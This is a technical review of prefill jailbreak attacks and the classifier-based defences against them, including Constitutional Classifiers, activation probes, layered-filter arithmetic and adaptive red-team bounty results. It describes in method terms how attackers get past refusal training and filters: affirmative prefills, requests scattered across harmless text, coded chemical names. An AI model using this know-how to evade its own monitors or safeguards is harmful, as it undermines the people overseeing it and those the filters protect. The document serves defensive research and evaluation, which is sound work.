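A reasoning stage can apparently make a model safer or less safe. GPT-OSS was safer when it reasoned, with or without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 was much less safe when it reasoned, and without a prefill most of its harmful content seems to have come from the reasoning. Qwen3-14B produced more harmful content in its reasoning when it wasn't attacked, but was more resistant to the best single attack strategy. Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next Thinking, mostly still reasoned when an attack was meant to make them skip that stage.

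Skipping the reasoning left the attacker with a less accurate model. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With its reasoning skipped and a prefill in place, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost every strategy, and by 17 to 38 points under the three most effective ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell by 14.8 points on average.

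The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most strategies, so most of GPT-OSS's loss probably came from the missing reasoning rather than the prefill. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts the model can recall without much reasoning. The loss would matter more to someone who needed the model to work out something new.

### Hosted models

On hosted models, the researcher can't see what else the provider is running, so a low success rate may reflect the model, a filter or both. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked six hosted models that accepted prefills, using 520 requests from AdvBench. They first used the same prefill for every request, then had a second language model rewrite it after each failure.

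They also ran two controls, one that prefilled text unrelated to the request and one that asked for a particular opening in the prompt instead of prefilling it. The table shows the percentage of requests for which another language model judged the reply harmful.

| Model | Fixed opening | Rewritten opening | Unrelated opening | Opening requested in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 | 99.2 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
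| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1 | 99.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7 | 87.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5 | 85.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1 | 22.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The controls show that prefilling the reply with arbitrary text is not enough, and that asking the model to begin with a given opening is a poor substitute for prefilling it. On the four models from other companies, the prefill clearly caused the attacks to succeed. These models are now old, but the comparison is the best evidence that prefilling through an API works for the same reason as prefilling on one's own machine.

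The Claude results are harder to interpret because replies to the rewritten openings often broke off after a few words, which made Li and colleagues suspect that a separate filter was stopping them. If so, the low success rates measure the model and the filter together. Those low rates also don't extend to other attacks. An existing method that rewrites the request and sets it in an invented scenario worked on 63.7% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without prefill, and on 85.8% when combined with a rewritten opening.

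*Sockpuppeting*, from the security vendor Trend Micro (TrendAI), reports much lower success rates on more recent models. It describes a test of 11 models but lists results for only ten. The company made 420 attempts on each, trying to get the model to write malicious code or reveal its system prompt. The attack succeeded most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a rate of 15.7%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Three of the ten models were accessed through interfaces that rejected the prefill, so the attack never reached them.

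In TrendAI's tests, every model that accepted the prefill was at least partly vulnerable, but there was no baseline without a prefill, so the results can't show how much the prefill contributed. Most of the successes came from variants that also added fake earlier turns in which the model had agreed to cooperate. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded twice in 420 attempts, both times by presenting the harmful text as something to repeat.

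The two GPT models also may not have received a working prefill. An interface can accept a final assistant message but treat it as complete, so the model starts a new message instead of continuing it. TrendAI did not distinguish this case from one where the model could continue the message. TrendAI also sells the scanner it used for the test and recommends it at the end of the article.

Anthropic can test its own models without outside filters and could settle some of these questions, but the system cards it publishes with new models describe prefill attacks mostly in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls the attacks "sometimes effective". An internal evaluation found the weakness "quite serious" in an early version of the model, and targeted changes then reduced it to levels "only slightly worse than prior models". The passage gives no success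 rate for prefill attacks, and its only figure, about 25%, is for a different attack that fills the prompt with a long invented dialogue.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model is slightly less susceptible than Opus 4.5 to "full-turn prefill", which inserts complete harmful messages into the earlier conversation. This is not a prefill attack in the sense used here. Anthropic describes the unfinished kind, where the model has to complete a message, as more powerful. The company's automated tester could still use that kind on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic told the scoring model not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of the scores because customers could no longer prefill this way. A better score on this card is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave if an attacker could write the start of its response.

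Anthropic reports "a few minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility" in the later Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Customers can't prefill an unfinished message on these models either, so "prefill" here probably also refers to complete invented messages.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

Qwen3-32B appears in two of these studies. Struppek and colleagues report an all-strategies rate of 97.8% for it, and TrendAI reports 3.3%. Much of that gap can come from the unit of counting. TrendAI divides successes by attempts, while the all-strategies rate needs only one success in 115. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, then 115 of them would succeed at least once with probability

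$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{115} \approx 0.98.$$

The close match with 97.8% is a coincidence, since attempts at the same request are not independent and the two studies used different requests, openings and judges. But it shows that the same behaviour could be reported as a rate of 3% or 98%.

Li and colleagues' figures aren't comparable with those on either scale. Their rewriting method repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit, so each success may follow an unstated number of failed attempts. Their judge checked replies for harmful information, whereas Struppek and colleagues counted a reply only if two judges found that it gave strong, actionable help. The rates of 99.6% for DeepSeek V3 in one study and 96.1% for DeepSeek-R1 in the other therefore give no reason to think that V3 is more vulnerable.

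Even the choice of requests can change which model looks more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues used the same models, strategies and judges on both of their benchmarks. On ClearHarm, the best single strategy worked on 96.1% of requests to DeepSeek-R1 and 73.7% of requests to GLM-4.7. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 66.8% and 72.5%, so GLM-4.7 looked slightly more vulnerable.

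## What can each kind of classifier see when the attacker writes the opening?

Suppose a customer of a hosted model asks how to make a dangerous chemical and prefills the reply with eight words that sound like the start of a helpful answer, which the model then continues. The conversation now has three parts: the request, the prefill and the model's continuation. Most classifiers are designed for only a request and a reply, so the operator has to decide whether to treat the prefill as part of the request or the reply.

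| Design | What it reads | Where the prefill goes |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | What the customer sent, before the model generates anything | Part of the request if the software passes on every message, including the unfinished reply; otherwise neither |
| Output classifier | The reply without the request | Part of the reply if the software puts it back in front of the continuation; otherwise neither |
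| Exchange classifier | The request and the reply together | Part of the reply, unless the software builds the transcript from only the user's message and the generated text |
| Streaming classifier | The same text as an output or exchange classifier, scored as it grows | The same as for the design it builds on |
| Activation probe on the request | The model's activations at the request's tokens | Neither |
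| Activation probe on the reply | The model's activations at the reply's tokens | Part of the reply; it influences every activation after it, even if the probe doesn't score the prefill itself |

In this example the request is easy for the input classifier to flag because the customer hasn't disguised it. The classifier gives it the same score as it would without the prefill. But when an API accepts prefills, a classifier that reads only the user's message misses anything the customer writes in the prefill. A vague request can look harmless when the harmful part is in the prefill.

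An output classifier can find harmful instructions in the continuation even if the model's refusal training failed, but it may not receive the opening. In Anthropic's example about the Latin word for ant, the API returned only the letter "C", without the text that the customer had prefilled. If a developer sends only the returned text to the classifier, the reply starts mid-sentence and may refer to a substance that only the prefill names. Joining the prefill to the returned text before classification avoids this.

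When Struppek and colleagues attacked reasoning models, the harmful content was often in the reasoning, followed by a refusal in the final answer. A classifier that reads only the final answer would pass such a reply, which is a mistake if the provider shows users the reasoning.

A probe on the reply can't accidentally miss the prefill, since the model has already processed it. But the attacker's words then affect the activations the probe reads. Kwon measured how far a small model's activations pointed in the "harmful" direction as it began to answer harmful requests. The value was 2.80 in an ordinary reply, 0.22 after an affirmative prefill, and −0.82 after a prefill that introduced a fun fact. Kwon treats these numbers only as an illustration, because they depend on the words at that position. For the same reason, a probe that scored only the start of the reply would partly measure the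 attacker's choice of words.

### Why a prefill cannot change the reading of the request

Chat models are usually causal transformers, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the activation at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and let $h_t^{(0)}$ be the numbers that represent the token $x_t$ itself. Each layer then computes

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\!\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

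At layer 0, each activation depends only on its own token. If each activation at one layer depends only on tokens up to its own position, the formula implies the same for the next layer, and so for every layer. Therefore, if the request ends at position $n$, a prefill that starts at position $n+1$ cannot affect $h_n^{(\ell)}$.

A probe that reads the request's activations therefore gives exactly the same score with and without the prefill. So does an input classifier that reads the request as text, because the prefill doesn't change that text. Kwon calls such a monitor immune to the attack by construction, and notes that production input classifiers such as Llama Guard already read the request.

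This immunity doesn't make the monitor accurate. If the prefill can't change the score, catching a prefill attack is the same task as telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a monitor that is bad at this will be exactly as bad under attack. Such a monitor also has no information about what the prefill contains.

### How accurate Kwon's detector was

Kwon's detector is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the request. In a test on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it caught every harmful request and had no false positives. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the detector's mean score was 0.975 for requests the model answered under attack, 0.966 for harmful requests the model refused without a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

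This was an easy test, because an AdvBench request and an Alpaca instruction look very different. Kwon then used the XSTest benchmark, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The table compares the original detector with one that Kwon also trained on harmful requests from a second source. A false positive here is a safe prompt that scores above 0.5.

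| Training data | Mean score, unsafe prompts | Mean score, safe prompts | False positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and a second source | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

The original detector had a mean score of 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which use different phrasing. Many of the XSTest prompts must have scored well below the requests it was trained on, though a mean score of 0.49 is not a 49% detection rate.

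The AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, barely changed when Kwon added the second source. Retraining raised the scores of safe and unsafe prompts together, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and didn't make the detector better at telling them apart. Kwon concludes that no one has yet built a detector that works across sources of harmful requests.

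The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker changes the request. Adversarial strings, encodings and disguises alter the tokens that the monitor reads, and Kwon found that they can weaken or displace the sign of harm in the activations. An attacker can also alter the request and prefill the reply in the same attack, as Li and colleagues did when they combined an invented scenario with a rewritten opening.

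The guarantee also does not cover attackers who have only a chat window, since they have to ask for the opening in their request. However, that instruction is visible to the input classifier, and the operator can train the classifier to recognise it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues combined an input classifier with a streaming output classifier, expecting one to catch some of what the other missed. The classifiers are called "constitutional" because their training data is based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that separate permitted content from restricted content. The example rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict instructions for purifying controlled chemicals.

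A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests and replies for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased them, applied known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. When the rules change, the team can generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole input inside a template that describes its task. The output classifier has an extra component that produces a score at every token, and its training minimises

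$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a regulariser that rewards predicting the next token. The second is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The label $y$ describes the complete reply, but the formula applies it at every position, so the classifier has to predict from the first few words whether the whole reply will be harmful.

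An affirmative opening shows what this does. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training replies with a given opening go on to become harmful. If the classifier predicts the probability $p$ at the end of the opening, its average penalty there is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. If half of the replies turn harmful, the best prediction is 0.5, even though the opening itself is innocent. That is reasonable as a forecast. But a threshold low enough to act on it would also cut off the other half of the replies.

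Sharma and colleagues also tried using the highest score so far as the prediction at each position, which improved performance. This matches how a streaming classifier works, since the software can't undo a decision to stop. But the classifier then learns from only the highest-scoring token in each reply, which can make training harder.

Faults in the surrounding software can also weaken the safeguard. During one test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

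### Why exchange reading replaced the original pair

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, after further testing found two weaknesses in the original pair of classifiers. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it across a longer, harmless-looking text. They could also get the model to use metaphors or innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the reply made sense only alongside the request. The input classifier was meant to catch requests that set up such a code, but if one got through, the output classifier could not interpret the reply.

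The team replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then reads the reply along with the request, in small batches of tokens as the model generates them. The team didn't need to train a new classifier because the existing input classifier worked well when given the reply too. The change used about 50% more compute because a larger model had to read the replies, but testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per query.

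Showing the classifier the request alongside the output should also help against prefills, because a continuation that looks like an ordinary laboratory procedure can then be recognisable as an answer to a harmful request. Including the prefill would still help, since the exchange classifier can only interpret the text that the software gives it.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

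To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. The operator can set its threshold low because it doesn't block anything itself, so a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user.

The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit per exchange and reads 10% of exchanges, the two together use about $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ units per exchange on average. The smaller one accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. Any further large saving had to come from the smaller classifier, which reads every exchange.

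The final version uses an activation probe for that part. The guarded model has already computed its activations to write the reply, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small external classifier needs about 8 billion.

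The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores,

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where each $z$ is a logit, a score that is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above one half. The system uses a combined score, so a confident probe can outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier, and the reverse. If the probe never raises the alarm, however, the external classifier doesn't read the exchange at all. However good the external classifier is, the system as a whole can't catch more than the probe sends it.

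### What the probe learns from a harmless opening

At each token $t$, the probe computes a logit $W^\top \psi_t + b$, where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average this over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} \left( W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b \right).$$

Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8. Without averaging, that one token would give a probability of harm above 99.9% and could end a harmless reply. The average logit is about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of 20%. In live use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

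The second change is to the loss. The label still describes the whole exchange, but the positions no longer count equally. Each one gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'} / \tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability and the temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that the probe considers harmful get nearly all the weight.

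In this example, the probe scores a harmful reply at 40 positions. The first 20 are a harmless opening, and the probe correctly gives each a logit of −4. The other 20 contain the harmful instructions, and the probe gives each a logit of 4. In a harmless reply of the same length, the probe wrongly gives four positions a logit of 4 and the rest −4. The table compares the loss for the two replies.

| Reply | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
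|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with a short false alarm | 0.42 | 4.01 |

With equal weights, nearly all of the loss on the harmful reply comes from the opening, so training would push the probe to treat harmless words as a sign of harm. Softmax weighting almost removes the opening from the loss, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. The false alarm adds nearly ten times as much to the loss as it would with equal weights. That suits a streaming classifier, where one false alarm is enough to stop a reply.

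An affirmative prefill is one such harmless opening. Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens, but the probe can score the opening as harmless and still flag the response when the instructions begin. Because this warning comes later, the user may already have received the start of the harmful text.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks. Probes without smoothing or softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. When it used all layers, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It nearly matched the external classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

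### The arithmetic of layers

When an input classifier, a model and an output classifier stand in a row, an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{input passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{input passes}) \times P(\text{output passes} \mid \text{both}).$$

Suppose that the model complies with 3% of harmful requests without a prefill and 97% with one. The 3% is invented for this example, and the 97% is close to what Kwon measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the classifiers together miss 5% of harmful exchanges, a harmful request succeeds $0.03 \times 0.05 = 0.15\%$ of the time without a prefill and $0.97 \times 0.05 = 4.85\%$ of the time with one.

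The classifiers work equally well with and without the prefill, but the attack is 32 times more likely to succeed with it. This is because the prefill bypasses the model's refusal training, which had been stopping most of the requests that the classifiers missed. A company that tested only the whole system, without prefills, would measure the 0.15% success rate and could easily attribute it to the classifiers when much of the protection came from the model's refusals.

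People often estimate the share of attacks that gets past both classifiers by testing each one separately and multiplying the miss rates. If an input classifier misses 20% of attacks and an output classifier misses 25%, this gives 5%. The estimate is only right if the two classifiers' errors are independent.

Suppose instead that 80% of harmful requests are plainly worded and 20% are obscure. The input classifier misses 5% of the plain ones and 80% of the obscure ones, while the output classifier misses 10% and 85%. Overall, they still miss 20% and 25%. But the share that gets past both is now

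$$0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 = 14\%.$$

With a compliance rate of 97%, the attack succeeds 13.6% of the time, almost three times as often as the separate tests would suggest. A request that gets past one classifier is likely to get past the other, so the second layer adds much less protection than it seems to.

The model can also tend to comply with the same harmful requests that the classifiers miss. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests may be complying mainly with those that don't look harmful, which are also hard for a classifier to recognise. The last row of the table assumes that, without a prefill, the model refuses every plain request and complies with 15% of the obscure ones.

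| Assumption | Success without prefill | Success with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.15% | 4.85% |
| Both classifiers miss the same kind of request | 0.42% | 13.6% |
| The model also complies with only that kind when there is no prefill | 2.0% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the prefill makes the attack about seven times more likely to succeed, rather than 32 times. The system is much weaker even without the prefill, because refusal training helped least where the classifiers were weakest.

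Correlated errors have a different effect when a second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful exchanges. If either can block a reply, together they miss 0.25% when their errors are independent and 5% when they miss the same exchanges. If both have to flag a reply before it is blocked, as in this arrangement, they miss 9.75% when their errors are independent and 5% when they miss the same exchanges. Two layers can therefore catch fewer attacks than one if the second is there mainly to save money or reduce false positives.

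Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this by setting a low threshold for the first layer and then averaging the scores. Averaging works best when the two scores make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also worked better than combining the two external ones. The team chose the weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which probably makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the external classifier.

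### Direct tests of filters under prefill

Very few published studies have run a filter on a prefilled model's output and counted what it missed. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared several defences and found that conventional content filters gave limited protection. A detector that checked the relationship between the prompt and the prefill worked better. That makes sense, since a few words of agreement contain nothing harmful, and only the request shows what the attacker wants the model to agree to.

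Such a detector needs the prefill as separate text, which an operator has when customers enter it in an API field but not when they ask for the opening in the prompt. The detector also must not flag ordinary prefills, such as the curly bracket that makes a model output JSON.

Vega and colleagues' check of their own judge is also a direct test, although they didn't intend it as one. If the human reader was right that 91% of the replies were harmful, Llama Guard, which flagged 66%, missed at least 25 of every 91 harmful replies, or about 27%. The test covered only one early guard model and one small Llama-2 model, but the mixture of apologies and harmful content that misled Llama Guard could easily recur whenever a prefilled model's refusal training takes effect too late.

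Struppek and colleagues ran two guard models on far more prefilled replies. The guard models labelled a great many of them harmful, so they can evidently recognise harm in a continuation even without the prefill. But the results can't give a detection rate, because the same labels determined which attacks counted as successful, and a harmful reply that the guard models missed would have counted as a failed attack.

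*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) tested jailbreaks against complete systems with input and output filters, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. This suggests that attack success rates measured on unprotected models overstate the danger to hosted services. However, the finding is about jailbreaks in general, not prefill attacks. "At least one filter" is also a generous standard, since an operator who ran every filter to meet it would get all of their false positives too.

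*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no separate test of prefill attacks either. The testers had API access to the guarded models, the last of which, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before Anthropic withdrew prefill. Some testers may have tried prefill attacks, but the paper doesn't separate those results from the results of other attacks.

The gap has a lot to do with researchers usually studying prefill attacks on open models, which they can run without any filter, while the companies that run the filters rarely publish separate figures for prefill. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models depend mainly on safeguards inside the model.

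## How well do classifier systems hold up against attackers who adapt?

There are few direct tests of classifiers under prefill, so the best evidence about them comes from tests in which people could attack them more or less as they liked. Anthropic has run several of these tests, with cash prizes. Such tests are more informative than replaying known jailbreaks, which is still how many developers test their defences.

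### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

Let $s(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$. A developer who tests a fixed list of attacks $A_0$ learns the highest success rate on that list. A real attacker can choose from the set $A$ of all possible attacks, and

$$\max_{a \in A_0} s(a, D) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a, D).$$

A fixed list of attacks can therefore overstate a defence's strength but never understate it. The overstatement is likely to be large when the developer had the list, or a similar one, while building the defence, because training on known attacks lowers $s$ for those attacks and similar ones but may lower it very little for others.

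*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard list of attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

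Four of the 12 defences were classifiers that screen text for attacks. An automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. I would not expect the same numbers for the classifiers around a hosted chat model.

Three of the four classifiers were small models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The search also had access to each classifier's confidence score, which customers of a hosted model normally can't see. Still, combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues consider such detectors useful mainly against unsophisticated attackers.

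*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on 420 fixed cases had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. But the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, drawn from those already known to be vulnerable, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

Recent commercial models show the same pattern at lower rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% across 50,000 attempts with a tool that combines known disguises, while adaptive attacks did clearly better. The study's success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the point release that followed, so a good result for one version apparently doesn't carry over to the next.

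### What an adaptive test has to allow

Security researchers have assumed since the 19th century that an attacker knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues want tests of language model defences to follow the same rule, with human testers given details of every defence in place. One of the 12 defences they tested, MELON, relies partly on a hidden prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Their search beat it 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A test that kept the design secret would have overstated how well MELON holds up once its design is public.

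For a test to be realistic, testers must also learn at least whether the system blocked each attempt, which is usually all an attacker learns from a hosted model. Extra feedback, such as a score, makes the test stricter and can partly make up for testers having only weeks when real attackers can keep going for years.

Researchers disagree more about how much time and computing power a test should allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit, because they want to know whether a defence can be beaten at all and don't regard a few days of computing as a serious barrier. A developer may reasonably try to stop only attackers with little skill or patience, but then the test can show only that the defence stops those attackers.

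Tests must let attackers combine methods, and some of the attackers should be human. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since there were over 500 of them and only one had to succeed, but the search alone would still have missed real weaknesses.

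An adaptive test of prefill attacks would let attackers see what the classifier blocks, then change the request, the prefill and the earlier messages together. In studies so far, researchers have mostly adapted prefill attacks to the model rather than to a classifier. Struppek and colleagues ran no filter, and Li and colleagues rewrote the prefill after each failure without knowing whether the model or a filter had caused it.

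*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several defences against an adversary who knows them. It presents the results as the outcome of a harder test rather than a correction of the earlier papers, which is fairer to the original developers. It also reports that the budget did not cover an adaptive attack on one defence.

### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Each tester received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak got the model to answer.

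The programme meets most of the conditions for an adaptive test. Testers knew the system's architecture and could use any prompting technique. For most of the programme, they could also resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that the testers worked 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

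None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine had answers to more than six questions in that much detail. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had more than five qualifying answers, and the most successful tester had six across all of their reports.

This is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The team later reduced that to about 1.74% with better-trained classifiers for the same subject. But the testers had not attacked the new version, so the team could only replay a sample of the testers' old prompts against it. A fixed list of prompts doesn't show how well the new version would resist attackers who adapt to it.

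The grading also had a weakness. In many of the best-scoring reports, testers had replaced the harmful question with a vaguer, innocent-sounding one, or had obtained very long answers that happened to cover many of the points on the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Results also varied by question, with over 30 reports answering the easiest one at the half-detail standard and only four answering the hardest.

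To explain why partial answers are less dangerous, Sharma and colleagues model a technical process with 50 steps. Someone with an unguarded model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers in place, the attacker has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, which again gives a probability of 0.95, and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one, which gives 0.5. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, and the chance of completing the whole process falls by a factor of

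$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

Sharma and colleagues' own figure, a median from sampling, is about 100,000. Both numbers depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker cannot repeat a failed step. An attacker who notices the failure and asks again would lose far less, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real processes allow some recovery.

A separate public challenge in 2025 did produce a universal jailbreak. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of them used a single method for all eight.

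### Four designs and one protocol

Anthropic's next round of tests compared four designs: the original pair of input and output classifiers, the single exchange classifier, the two-stage version with a small classifier in front of a larger one, and the final system with an activation probe in front. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers API access to the guarded model and eight questions about the same kinds of weapons, and asked them to find one strategy that got detailed answers to all eight.

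For each question, the team collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn them into a rubric, a list of the key pieces of information. Language models then checked each tester's answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

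Suppose the unguarded model scores 10 points on every question. An attack that scores 5 points on six questions and nothing on the other two counts as high-risk. One that scores 10 points on five questions and nothing on the other three does not, although it obtained more information in total. The definition gives more weight to how many questions an attack gets answered than to how fully, because the team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks.

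The campaigns differed in length, so Cunningham and colleagues compared the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. Computation in the table is relative to the original pair.

| Design | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
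|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found weaknesses in the final system 3.7 times less often per query than in the original pair, but the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between the last three designs. The reduction in computing power is much more certain, with the final system using less than a fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses.

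Four of the 13 attacks on the original pair got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. In the bounty programme, nobody got all eight from the two-stage version or the final system. The five high-risk attacks on the two-stage version took 33 hours on average, and the only one on the final system took 30. The final system lasted the longest of the four designs before testers found a high-risk vulnerability. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in total.

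In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the final system's classifiers scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. They would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 44% for the prototype. This drop is the more important advance, since it shows that a system can resist a serious bounty programme and still be usable.

The four campaigns differed, however. For the last two designs, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics for practice, and raised the top prize to $35,000, with more of the money going to attacks that answered more questions. Most of these changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find or more worthwhile, which makes the later results more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder. The guarded models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters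 little for the first two designs because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty programme's result of zero therefore reflects only what its participants found for the reward offered. The paper has no such footnote for the final system, but this is weak evidence that the final system is more robust, because the two systems are closely related.

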